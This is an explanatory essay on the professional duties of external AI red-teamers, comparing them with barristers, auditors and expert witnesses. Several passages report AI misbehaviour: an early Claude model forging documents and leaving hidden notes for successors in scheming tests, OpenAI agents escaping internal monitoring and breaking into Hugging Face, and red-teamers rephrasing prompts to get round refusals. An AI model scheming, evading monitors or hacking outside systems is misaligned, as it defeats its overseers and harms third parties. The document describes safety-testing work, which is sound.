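# Professional duties of external AI red-teamers: accepting work and screening findings

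## Who tests AI systems from outside, and what does the work involve?

External AI red-teamers are people and organisations outside an AI developer who try to make its systems fail or cause harm, so that the weaknesses they find can be dealt with. They might look for a chatbot that explains how to build a weapon once the user rephrases the request, or an image generator that produces forbidden pictures. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used external red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) recount in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Other testers probe public products without asking permission.

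External testers face two questions of professional duty. The first is whether they may choose which developers to work for or should accept any suitable job, as barristers in England and Wales must accept almost any client. The second is how thoroughly they should check an apparent failure before making it public.

### Red-teaming, evaluation and audit

The word "red-teaming" came to AI from military exercises and computer security. Ahmad and colleagues take their definition from a 2023 US Executive Order, which describes "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", usually by a team acting as an adversary would. Practitioners agree on this general description but differ beyond it. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, two red-teamers at outsourcing firms described their job as simulating attacks to find technical risks, while five other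 participants emphasized catching harmful content before the public sees it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds that AI red-teaming has no coherent theory behind it. It reports that, in practice, teams aim for coverage of every way a given system could do harm.

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says its members' capability assessments check whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. Many evaluations are automated. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes these as repeatable tests that score each item without direct human judgement, often by using a second language model. Evaluators can compare models' scores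 because every model gets the same questions.

When a question fails, a red-teamer changes it. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a dangerous compound, a chemist on the team may write the compound's name in a different notation and ask again. One success shows that the safeguard can be bypassed, but a week without success shows much less, because another tester might have thought of something else.

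In practice, red-teaming and evaluation overlap. OpenAI took prompts that red-teamers had written against DALL-E 3, used GPT-4 to generate many more like them, and turned the result into an automated evaluation. Scale AI, which sells testing, reports its red-teaming results as rates. Its guide *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) gives results for 1,849 prompts tested on a range of models. The leading open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) gave a forbidden answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model had a rate below 16%, and two had rates below 1%.

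An audit checks a company's controls and records against a standard. California passed a law on the subject in 2026, and under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) a "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that state law requires for an AI system. An auditor could finish such a job without once attacking the model. Some of what the Frontier Model Forum calls "confirmation" comes close to this: an outsider reruns the developer's own tests, reviews whether a test measures what it claims to measure, or reads through the reasoning that led from the results to a decision to release. In Britain "AI assurance" is the name for the whole family. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy, safe, secure and working as intended. (BCS is the British chartered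 institute for computing.)

### How independent is an external tester?

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel's summary of a 2025 paper with 34 authors, classifies testing by how closely the tester is tied to the developer. First-party testing happens entirely in-house, second-party testers have a contract with the developer, and third-party testers have none. Longpre and Appel present these categories as a spectrum with grey areas.

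Most of the industry uses "third-party" more loosely, for anyone not on the developer's staff. The Frontier Model Forum gives METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test advanced models, as examples of third-party assessors. When either works under an agreement with a developer, it is a second party in Longpre and Appel's scheme. Two plainer terms avoid this conflict. A *contracted tester* works under an agreement with the developer, paid or unpaid. An *unaffiliated tester* has no agreement beyond the terms that every user accepts.

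A contracted tester may see a model months before the public does, but can usually disclose only what the agreement permits. An unaffiliated tester is free of that restriction but works on the released product, and may break its terms of use by testing it. Longpre and Appel point out that providers' terms can prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of such clauses discourages researchers from investigating.

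### Who does the work

Five kinds of tester were active in 2026.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR are the best-known external testers. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave six METR researchers employee-level access to assess its risks. Security professionals quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* mostly welcomed the step, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR has also agreed with OpenAI to examine alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend) and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

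Commercial firms test for a fee. Scale AI is one.

Government institutes form a third group. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) belongs to a network of such institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The network agreed on its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. An institute that examines an unreleased model by arrangement with its developer counts as a contracted tester even if the developer does not pay it.

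Developers also recruit individual experts for knowledge their own staff lack. OpenAI had scientists test how well its o1 models could develop biological experiment protocols. Ahmad and colleagues also mention law, medicine and regional politics as fields where outsiders see what engineers miss. A current example is Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which Siva Kumar (2026) describes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts.

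Bounty hunters look for flaws in the hope of a reward, and many report them through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd. Longpre and Appel complain that AI companies' bounty programmes often pay only for security flaws, so someone who finds a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice may have nowhere to claim a reward. Bounty hunters fall in one of the grey areas, between ordinary users and contracted testers. Those who answer an open call under published rules are close to ordinary users, while those who join a private programme and sign a confidentiality agreement are effectively contracted testers.

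The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, writes that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work on the most advanced models, and that few people combine skill in testing AI with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. Developers have an interest in saying that acceptable critics are scarce, but if they are right, a tester who refuses work is harder to replace.

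### From first approach to published report

An engagement usually begins with the developer's own staff. In Ahmad and colleagues' account, they first ask what they do not know about the model and who might misuse it. They then choose the areas to test, followed by testers suited to those areas. Outsiders can add more areas later.

The developer then approaches a tester, and they discuss the scope of the work, access, pay, confidentiality and what the tester may publish. The tester's first of two decisions is whether to take the work. Testers can also bargain over the terms, so they rarely face a simple choice between accepting and refusing.

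Next comes access, which shapes what anyone can find. Ahmad and colleagues set out the trade-offs:

- A model without its safety measures shows the dangers underneath, but it behaves differently from the product that people will use, and the findings may be out of date by release.
- A model with its safeguards in place shortly before launch is nearer to the real thing, though it may still lack the enforcement and detection that surround a live product.
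- The released system is exactly what users get, but by then users have got it.

Some 2026 agreements go well beyond this. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has promised METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access that depends on what each evaluation needs. It can include saved copies of models from different points in training, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible. OpenAI signed these agreements after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face over the summer, and it acknowledges that they also help meet a commitment it made to the White House.

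Testing may be manual, with a person writing prompts and reading the answers, or automated, with one model generating attacks on another. Often it is both. OpenAI asks its red-teamers to record each finding in a set format, with the prompt and output, the category of harm, a risk rating, and notes on how they arrived at the rating.

At this point the tester has a set of *candidate failures*, which are unchecked outputs or actions that look harmful. Some will turn out to be *false positives*. Others will become *confirmed failures* once the tester has reproduced them, judged them harmful and ruled out known testing errors. **The second decision is which of them to report, to whom, and in how much detail.** The checks behind that decision are called *screening*.

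Screening findings takes judgement, as a case from OpenAI's GPT-4o model illustrates. Red-teamers testing its speech feature found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice when answering. This could be seen as a fraud risk, since impostors could use a machine that copies voices, or as a product fault, since the assistant was meant to keep to its preset voices. Ahmad and colleagues treat it as both, and concede that outside testers and the company may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable. OpenAI built safeguards and new evaluations in response to the finding. Its staff sort findings by asking whether an existing policy covers each one and, if so, whether the output violates it. Where no policy applies, they decide whether to write one. A tester who leaves all the screening to the client is therefore also relying on the client's policies.

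The last step is a report to the developer. The public may see some of it if the developer summarises the findings in a system card, the document that companies such as OpenAI publish about a new model, or if the tester publishes separately. Goodfire's work under its agreement with OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish what it discovers.

An unaffiliated tester has no client to approach them or negotiate terms, so instead of deciding whether to accept work, they only choose a target. Screening findings becomes a bigger task, because there is no client to receive or dispute them. Longpre and Appel report that many researchers are unsure what to report and to whom, so they either keep quiet or tell a single developer, although the same flaw often exists in other companies' systems. They propose a standard report form and a central body to pass reports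 on.

### Is there a professional code or licence?

Contracts, general law and testers' own policies govern the work of external AI red-teamers. No binding professional code or licence specific to them appears to be in force at the end of 2026. Several bodies are working on more formal rules, and California is the furthest along.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, put a voluntary code of ethics first and left certification or registration for later. The consortium that is due to write the code began an initial one-year term in June 2026. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the code and a process for registering practitioners among the first year's outputs, so both are due around mid-2027. The consortium does not seem to have published a code yet.

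The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the governments' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, contains advice on how to run automated evaluations well. A tester who ignores it does not lose the right to practise.

Two recent cybersecurity schemes do not bind AI testers, though they could be mistaken for doing so. ISC2, a non-profit body for security professionals, introduced a global code of conduct in March 2026 (Milburn, 2026, *ISC2 launch a global code of conduct for cybersecurity professionals*). The code is for cybersecurity practitioners in general, and nothing requires an AI tester to sign up to it. CREST, which accredits security firms, launched an AI accreditation in July 2026 for firms that *use* AI in their security services. *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) describes it as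 an optional addition to existing requirements.

California's governor signed two relevant bills on 9 September 2026. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to draw up criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. Developers don't have to hire these organizations. In drawing up the criteria, the agency must consider, among other things, whether a candidate's pay is independent of its results.

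AB 1405 has more force. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without being on a state register. Registration requires a fee and disclosures but no examination. However, an auditor who breaches the duties that come with registration can be removed from the register and referred to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can meet most of these duties by following their profession's binding code.

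It is uncertain whether any of this will apply to red-teamers. Someone who tries to get weapons advice out of a chatbot is probably not conducting a covered audit, because they are testing the model rather than the legally required controls that the statute addresses. But California also requires large developers of frontier models to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and a red-team exercise meant to check whether a developer had done so might well count as a covered audit.

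AB 1405 requires auditors to turn down a job if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or if they would be judging their own work. It does not require them to accept any client. Auditors must give the audited company a report that includes the limits of the audit and any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, but the statute does not require them to show that report to the public.

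## Does a barrister's duty to accept any client apply to AI testers?

The *cab-rank rule* requires barristers in England and Wales to accept almost any suitable case, as the taxi driver at the front of a rank takes whoever comes next. This is nearly the reverse of California's rules for AI auditors. Barristers must defend even people they believe to be murderers, so perhaps testers should likewise work for developers they distrust.

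The analogy between barristers and AI testers mostly fails because a barrister argues for the client, while a tester reports on what the client has built. Some of the Bar's habits would still be worth copying.

### What the rule requires

In England and Wales, someone with a legal problem usually sees a solicitor, who brings in a barrister if the case needs a specialist or a courtroom advocate. The cab-rank rule governs that second step. The Legal Services Board's *Reflections on the cab rank rules* (2023) reproduces its text from the handbook of the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers. (The Legal Services Board oversees the regulators.)

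Rule rC29 applies mainly when a solicitor or other "professional client" offers a case to a self-employed barrister. If the case suits the barrister's experience, seniority and field, the barrister must take it regardless of who the client is, what the case is about, whether the funding is private or public, or what the barrister thinks of the client's character, cause or guilt. Under a companion rule, rC28, barristers may not withhold their services because they, or any section of the public, find the case or the client's beliefs objectionable.

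Rule rC30 lists the exceptions. Among other things, the duty lapses if:

- the case would clash with something already in the diary or need work outside ordinary hours;
- a mistake could cost more than the available insurance would cover;
- the case involves foreign work;
- the solicitor will not accept liability for the fee, or is an unacceptable credit risk;
- nobody has offered a proper fee, given the difficulty of the case, the barrister's seniority and the expenses;
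- the client wants terms other than the Bar Council's standard contract or the barrister's own published terms (unless legal aid or the Crown Prosecution Service is paying the barrister directly).

This text dates from October 2023. Version 5.0 of the handbook came into force in June 2026, and the Bar Standards Board (2026) describes the changes as new arrangements for handling complaints and some regulatory clarifications.

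### From Paine's trial to the modern Bar

The idea is much older than the handbook. *The Cab Rank Rule* (Flood and Hviid, 2013) cites a 1532 statement by the Scottish Court of Session that no advocate should, without very good cause, refuse anyone who offered a reasonable fee. It also describes the case of John Cook, who prosecuted Charles I after other lawyers had left town to avoid the job. When Cook was tried after the monarchy returned in 1660, he argued that he had been bound to accept any brief that came with a proper fee, but he was still executed.

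The classic defence of the rule comes from Thomas Erskine, who in 1792 represented Thomas Paine, the author of *Rights of Man*, against a charge of seditious libel. Erskine argued that an advocate who refuses a case because of what he thinks of the charge or the defence "assumes the character of the judge" before the time for judgement has come. Lord Pearce gave a more practical defence in the House of Lords in 1967. He observed that unpleasant people with apparently hopeless cases quite often turn out to be right, but a judge can only discover this if somebody has argued for them.

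Erskine and Pearce wanted every client to be able to find an advocate. The rule is also meant to protect the advocate. If barristers have to take the cases that come to them, the public has no reason to blame them for their clients. Baroness Deech, then chair of the Bar Standards Board, told the Law Gazette in 2013 that the rule "protects barristers who take unpopular causes" and reassures people that they can have a lawyer even if their case is controversial. The Bar Standards Board (2013) also claimed a commercial benefit, since without the rule a bank could pay leading barristers not to act against it, and its opponents would have to choose from those who were left.

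### American lawyers may mostly choose

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most states base their own, contain no general duty to accept clients. The closest is Rule 6.2, under which a lawyer should not try to avoid a court appointment to represent someone without good cause, which includes finding the client so repugnant that the work would suffer. Rule 1.16 sets out when a lawyer must refuse or withdraw, and allows withdrawal when a client insists on action the lawyer finds repugnant. Rule 1.2(b) addresses blame by stating that representing a client is not an endorsement of the client's views or activities.

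American scholars have asked when a lawyer might have a moral duty to accept a client. Flood and Hviid recount the legal scholar Charles Wolfram's example of a self-confessed Nazi who wants a lawyer to establish his right to broadcast vicious but legal propaganda. Wolfram thinks a lawyer should help such a man fight an unjust murder charge, but has no duty to help him win the right to broadcast. Acquitting him of murder would harm nobody, while the propaganda would harm Jewish and Black people. He also has not yet produced it and is free not to.

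The two countries may differ less than their rules suggest. Flood and Hviid cite another American scholar, Bradley Wendel, who points out that American lawyers cannot easily drop a client they have accepted.

### Does the rule work in practice?

In their report for the Legal Services Board, Flood and Hviid concluded that the cab rank rule was "redundant" as a rule. One reason was that it bound few lawyers. In 2010 England and Wales had 12,420 self-employed barristers and about 150,000 solicitors, who had no such duty. A solicitor could therefore turn away an unpopular client before any barrister had heard of the case. Doughty Street Chambers' *Is it time to re-assess the cab rank rule?* makes the same objection.

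Barristers who wanted to avoid the rule could do so. Flood and Hviid quote Lord Steyn, a senior judge, as saying that a barrister's clerk may have little enthusiasm for an unwanted case and is free to raise the fee. One clerk they interviewed had not thought about the rule for twenty years. Solicitors know informally which chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) prosecute and which defend, and send work accordingly. The Bar Standards Board told Flood and Hviid that it had made no disciplinary finding under the rule. That record is incomplete, because they also found a newspaper report of the Bar Council reprimanding a barrister in 2006 for refusing a gay immigrant's case.

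A famous case can make a lawyer's reputation, and several interviewees thought barristers would have queued to defend Anders Breivik, the Norwegian mass murderer. This suggests that notorious clients don't need the rule either. But in 1974 no senior barrister at first came forward to defend the men accused of the IRA's Birmingham pub bombings, and the Bar Council had to appeal for help. The Court of Appeal quashed all six men's convictions in 1991, so they were the kind of clients Lord Pearce had in mind. The rule already existed in 1974, which suggests that a duty to accept clients can be very important and still have little effect unless somebody insists on it.

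Both sides cited a more recent case in their support. After a gang rape and murder in Delhi in December 2012, a local bar association urged its members not to represent the accused. The Bar Council told the Law Gazette that the men's difficulties showed the value of the English rule. Flood and Hviid had already noted that all five men had lawyers by mid-January.

Ten years later the Legal Services Board was still doubtful. According to Legal Futures' *“Relatively straightforward” for barristers to avoid cab-rank rule*, the Board's staff wrote that a rejected client could hardly check a barrister's diary or test whether a fee was reasonable, and that strong claims for the rule might give the public "a degree of false assurance". Nick Vineall, who then chaired the Bar Council, told Legal Futures that barristers ring its ethics line about the rule and not uncommonly conclude during the call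 that they cannot decline the case. Flood had complained in 2013, in Legal Futures' *Flood stokes cab-rank rule argument*, that his critics relied on assertion instead of evidence. Vineall's account is anecdotal, but it is relevant evidence that the rule may change what conscientious barristers do, even if it cannot catch those who evade it.

### Should barristers have to help with anything legal?

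The philosopher Tim Dare defends the lawyer's neutrality on moral grounds in *Counsel of Rogues?* (2009). He argues that people in a free society disagree about what is good, and use the law to settle what each may do despite that disagreement. A lawyer who pressed only the claims he approved of would let his own moral views override other people's legal rights. Dare thinks lawyers should pursue their clients' legal rights vigorously, but should not seek every advantage that the law could be made to give.

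In March 2023 more than 120 lawyers challenged this view. Calling themselves Lawyers Are Responsible, they declared that they would withhold their services from new fossil-fuel projects and from "action against climate protesters exercising their democratic right of peaceful protest" (RollOnFriday, *Top lawyers refuse prosecute climate protestors*). The first signatories included twelve junior barristers and six King's Counsel, according to Kingsley Napley's *Should ‘good’ barristers be allowed to decline to act for ‘bad’ clients?* (2023). Most of the other signatories were already free to choose their clients.

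Lawyers Are Responsible's *Debate on the Cab Rank Rule and Legal Representation* (2023) accepts that the rule serves justice and that mere disagreement with a client is no ground for refusal, and the group did not want to abolish it. On its website, quoted in Radio Free's *UK lawyers sign declaration of conscience not to prosecute peaceful climate protesters* (2023), the group explains that a barrister who defends an accused murderer is helping to ensure a fair trial. It saw work on a new oil field as quite different. Paul Powlesland, one of the barristers, compared such work to advising a killer on how to commit serial murders, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *In Landmark Pledge, British Lawyers Say They Won’t Act in the Interest*. This is Wolfram's distinction between defending someone over past conduct and helping them with what they plan to do next.

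The minutes of the Bar Council (2023) record the debate that followed in April. Leon Kazakos, a criminal barrister, warned that exceptions to the rule tend to hurt the most vulnerable clients. Stephen Kenny, who chaired the Council's ethics committee, pointed out that the handbook already has a "safety valve". Barristers must refuse a case if there is a real risk that they could not stay independent. This might cover someone too troubled by conscience to do the job, but sympathy with climate protesters would probably not be enough.

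The regulator took no action against barristers for signing, but reserved its position on what would happen if one of them actually refused a case, according to Legal Futures' *No cab-rank rule breach*. Jolyon Maugham, who had signed, called this "quite a fine distinction", because a barrister who announces that he will refuse certain work is unlikely to be offered it.

### The argument for AI testers, step by step

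A cab-rank rule for testers would need an argument something like this:

1. A developer that wants its system tested has a claim on testers' help, as an accused person has on a lawyer's.
2. If testers choose their clients, some developers will find nobody competent to do the work.
3. A tester who refuses a client prejudges something that others should decide.
4. Nobody can fairly blame a tester for the client, because to test a system is not to endorse its developer.
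5. So a tester should accept any engagement that is within their competence, at a proper fee, when they have the time.

A developer has a weaker claim to an outside tester than an accused person has to a lawyer. The state can imprison an accused person, who may not get a fair hearing without a lawyer. A developer that cannot find an outside tester loses much less, because it can test the system with its own staff and will often be free to release it anyway. Dare's argument does not support the developer's claim either, since it concerns rights that the law has granted, and the law does not generally grant developers a right to outside testing. The claim would be far stronger if a government required an independent test before sale, because a developer that every tester refused could not sell its system. California's SB 813 does not go that far, since it leaves verification voluntary.

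An untested system could harm its users and other people, so if anyone has a claim to testing, it is mainly them. This supports accepting some disreputable clients, since the developer that testers trust least may have the system that most needs testing. But it also supports refusing work that would not benefit the public, such as a test whose results the developer could withhold. A barrister's duty does not depend on public benefit, because a competent defence is valuable to the accused even if nobody else learns from it.

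**Would some developers go untested?** Even if capable testers are as scarce as the Frontier Model Forum says, the best-known developers are probably the least likely to be turned down. Testing a famous model brings early access and attention, and attention is also why barristers might have queued to defend Breivik. A small company with little money is more likely to be left out. A cab-rank rule would not help it much, because testers could still refuse work that didn't pay a proper fee. The Legal Services Board's staff saw the same weakness in the barristers' rule, whose exceptions are less likely to affect privileged clients.

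Scarcity is also a reason not to take clients in the order they arrive. Each accused person has an equal claim to a defence, but some AI systems could do far more harm than others. A tester with one free month should spend it on the most dangerous system they can usefully examine, even if the developer of a harmless one asked first.

The Bar's commercial argument applies better to AI testers. Kenny told the Bar Council that a barrister cannot agree never to act against a particular client, so banks and insurers cannot "scoop the pool" by keeping all the best advocates on retainer. Practice may be looser, since a regulator told Flood and Hviid that the tax authority expects barristers who do its high-level work not to act for the other side. There are so few capable testers that a developer that hired one exclusively would deprive its competitors, and the public, of a check on the competitors'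 systems. Testers can avoid this by refusing exclusive contracts, without promising to work for everyone.

Erskine's argument that an advocate who refuses a client is playing the judge depends on how a court works. The Bar Standards Board's *BSB Handbook* requires barristers to act in the client's best interests, subject to a duty to the court that overrides all others. A barrister can safely be one-sided because an opponent answers and a judge or jury decides. A tester produces findings, which are worthless if they are one-sided.

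Testing also lacks reliable substitutes for the opponent and the judge. The developer's staff will dispute a finding that makes their system look dangerous, and they have the access and expertise to do it well. Nobody in a private engagement has the same incentive to dispute a finding that the system is safe. Unaffiliated testers may contradict it after release, usually with less access, and a government institute may examine the same model, but a tester can't count on either. The person who decides whether to release the system fills the judge's role, but usually works for the client. A tester therefore can't rely on the rest of the process to correct a misleading report.

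Part of Erskine's point still applies to AI testers. A tester who turns down a developer because they are already sure its model is dangerous has judged the model without the evidence. That objection doesn't apply to a tester who turns down a contract because it would hide the results, since they have judged only the contract.

Wolfram and the climate lawyers might object that a developer, unlike most criminal defendants, wants help with something it has yet to do. This is true of any test before release, but testing does not necessarily contribute to harm, just as an engineer who reports that a bridge is unsafe does not help it to collapse. Whether a test contributes to harm depends on how the developer uses the findings. The same findings could lead it to delay a release, or could help it fix a few embarrassing faults and launch sooner.

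Barristers avoid blame for their clients because they cannot refuse them. Testers can refuse, so agreeing to work for a developer may suggest that they think its safety work is serious. The developer can then name the tester in a system card, whatever the tester found. This could be a form of safetywashing (using safety work to look safer than one is). A tester might follow the American rule and state that testing is not endorsement. That would help, but readers would still know that the tester could have refused.

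A single tester that promised to accept any client would get only part of the Bar's protection, because the public would have to know about the promise and believe it, and there is no regulator to enforce it. The promise would also deprive the public of the information a refusal can give. Flood and Hviid note that if barristers could choose their clients, a refusal might signal something about the client's case and influence a jury. A court has good reason to suppress such signals, but the public has much less reason to want them suppressed when it is deciding whether to trust an AI system. If several respected testers turned a developer down because of its secrecy terms, customers and regulators would want to know.

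Even if we accept all four premises, the conclusion is hard to accept because of an exception that seems minor at the Bar. Barristers may refuse a private case unless it is offered on the standard contract or on terms they have published. AI testers have no common standard contract and negotiate their terms each time. A duty to accept any suitable engagement would force them to sign gagging clauses unless they could insist on their own terms, and then the duty would no longer bind them.

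Barristers also have more choice about clients who approach them without a solicitor, as Barrister Magazine's *Direct Access* explains. Developers usually approach testers directly, so the cab-rank rule does not fully apply even to the Bar's closest equivalent to their work.

### Auditors, expert witnesses and the devil's advocate

If testers are not much like advocates, they need another model, such as the financial auditor, who is also paid by the client but writes for shareholders, lenders and others who rely on the accounts. The US Supreme Court relied on this difference in *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), when it refused to give auditors' working papers the protection that lawyers' papers have. It reasoned that a lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and advocate, whereas an auditor who certifies public accounts also owes allegiance to investors and creditors. On this model,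 a tester should stay independent of the developer, state what they could not examine, and decline work that would compromise them. The comparison is weaker on method, because auditors check accounts against detailed standards, while a red-teamer is often looking for failures that nobody has yet described.

An expert witness is closer to the red-teamer in this respect, because a court calls on experts for judgement it lacks. In English civil courts, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the paying side. The Bar Standards Board's *Current version of the BSB Handbook* (2026) describes guidance, added in May 2026, that barristers must make sure experts understand this role and must not influence their objectivity. A tester following the expert's example would stay within their field, report findings that hurt the client as well as those that help, and refuse to let the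 client edit the conclusions. Experts have no general duty to take a case. They have an advantage over testers because the other side can cross-examine them and expose a weak opinion. But a party that dislikes its own expert's report can often leave it unused, much as a developer can shelve an unwelcome test.

The Catholic Church's devil's advocate is the closest match for the *attitude* of red-teaming. From 1587 until Pope John Paul II cut back the role in 1983, this official (formally the Promoter of the Faith) argued against candidates for sainthood, looking for flaws in their character and natural explanations for their miracles. He could press an objection he did not believe, because another official argued for the candidate and the Pope decided. The comparison supports a duty to attack the system as hard as possible, even if the tester likes the developer. It does not justify publishing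 every objection as a finding, because a tester's readers may never hear the reply.

The devil's advocate could not choose which candidates to oppose, but his post does little to support a cab-rank rule for independent testers. The Church ensured that every candidate was scrutinised by requiring them all to go through the procedure and paying an official to oppose them, rather than by relying on the conscience of independent critics. A government that wanted every powerful AI system to face an outside tester could similarly require developers to have their systems tested.

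## Does testing a developer's system do more good than refusing to?

Refusing to test a developer's system may do more harm than good, even when testers are free to refuse. A refusal keeps a respected tester's name off a dangerous product, but it may leave the product with a fault the tester would have found. The better choice depends on whether the developer would fix what the tester finds, how it would use the tester's name, and who would do the work instead.

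### The case for testing anyone

A developer with a large safety team will find many of its model's faults without help. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for deceptive behaviour, and according to Anthropic's system card, Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what Anthropic's own staff had seen. A company with hardly any safety staff would have learned much more from the same tests, which is the best reason to think that the worst-run developers need testers most.

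But a finding protects nobody until someone acts on it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a tester has a 30% chance of finding a new fault at a careful developer, which fixes nine faults in ten, and a 60% chance at a careless one, which fixes one in five. Testing would then have a 27% chance of leading to a fix at the careful developer and a 12% chance at the careless one. The argument for testing therefore works well for developers that lack skill or money, but less well for those that don't care.

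A tester who refuses could still examine the system independently after its release, but the results would come late. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that 13% of developers' reports on evaluations of their own models came after release, sometimes more than a year later. By then, many people may already be using a model they chose without that evidence, which makes the results less useful, whether they come from the developer or an outside tester.

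Testing everyone might also protect a tester's credibility. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. If METR had refused to work with one of the four, readers might have attributed its later criticism of that company to a grudge. However, credibility requires consistency, and a tester can be consistent while refusing some developers if it offers all of them the same terms and turns down any that reject them.

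Tests can be useful even if the developer changes nothing, because the results can help people decide how worried to be. For example, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that when current models game a task, they are not pursuing some very long-term goal beyond it.

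### Have outside findings changed a release?

Apollo's testing of an early version of Opus 4 is the best-documented case in which testing may have done more good than refusing. Apollo was looking for *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues a goal against its developers' intentions. In Apollo's artificial scenarios, the model forged legal documents and left hidden notes for its successors. Apollo thought the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally.

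Anthropic released a later version. Its staff had found that the early version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions, partly because they had accidentally left out a set of training data, and they changed the training in several ways. At launch they had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, and relied on their own similar scenarios to conclude that the problem was under control.

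Apollo Research later compared the early and released versions of the model in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. When testers gave the model a goal without stressing it, or no goal at all, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one. When they told it that nothing except the goal mattered, there was no significant difference. In hindsight, Apollo also doubted its own advice, because it had not known how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards would surround it. Anthropic might well have made the same changes without Apollo, but Apollo clearly added a second opinion, which the public could read because Anthropic published it.

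There is better evidence that outsiders change safeguards and test methods. OpenAI built new safeguards after red-teamers found GPT-4o imitating users' voices. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its tests of whether a malicious user could retrain the models for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company changed its testing procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. In 2026, METR and Redwood found ways for OpenAI's agents to escape the company's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

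OpenAI also claims that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions. It gives examples of improved methods and additional evidence, but none of a release that outsiders delayed or stopped. OpenAI did pause access to a model built for very long autonomous tasks after its own monitoring, during limited internal use, revealed unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed.

There seems to be no clear public case of an outsider's finding stopping a release by itself. Such cases could have gone unreported, since developers can fix a fault quietly, and METR let the four companies in its 2026 exercise withdraw at any point without an announcement.

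Late access makes such a case less likely. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that limited access, information and time can all make external evaluations less rigorous. A finding also has to be very alarming to postpone a launch that is two days away.

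A tester who refuses shouldn't expect to delay the release, because developers don't necessarily wait for a missing tester. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving UK AISI access, although it had let similar American bodies test the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

### The case for refusing some developers

One reason to refuse is that the developer could use the tester's name for safetywashing. The paper *Safetywashing* (2024) uses the term more narrowly, to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. It compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore advertise a better safety score that mostly reflects a more capable model.

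Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found the same risk in red-teaming in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They examined six exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found no standard for what developers should disclose. Specific examples of the harmful behaviour were public for only half of the exercises. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater".

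By 2026 outside testing had become part of the argument over regulation. In September the heads of six AI companies joined President Trump in announcing voluntary safety steps, including working with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR noted that the announcement signalled no government regulation for now. According to N1's *AI istraživači tvrde da im OpenAI ograničava provjeru sigurnosti njegovih modela*, OpenAI opposes stricter regulation, and its leaders argue that the industry can regulate itself, partly by letting independent evaluators in.

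Apollo was one of the evaluators OpenAI had given access. In December Alex Meinke, its head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the company's initial offer and that Apollo could request more access. Neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. If so, OpenAI's leaders would have had months to mention Apollo's involvement before anyone learned that the assessment was inconclusive.

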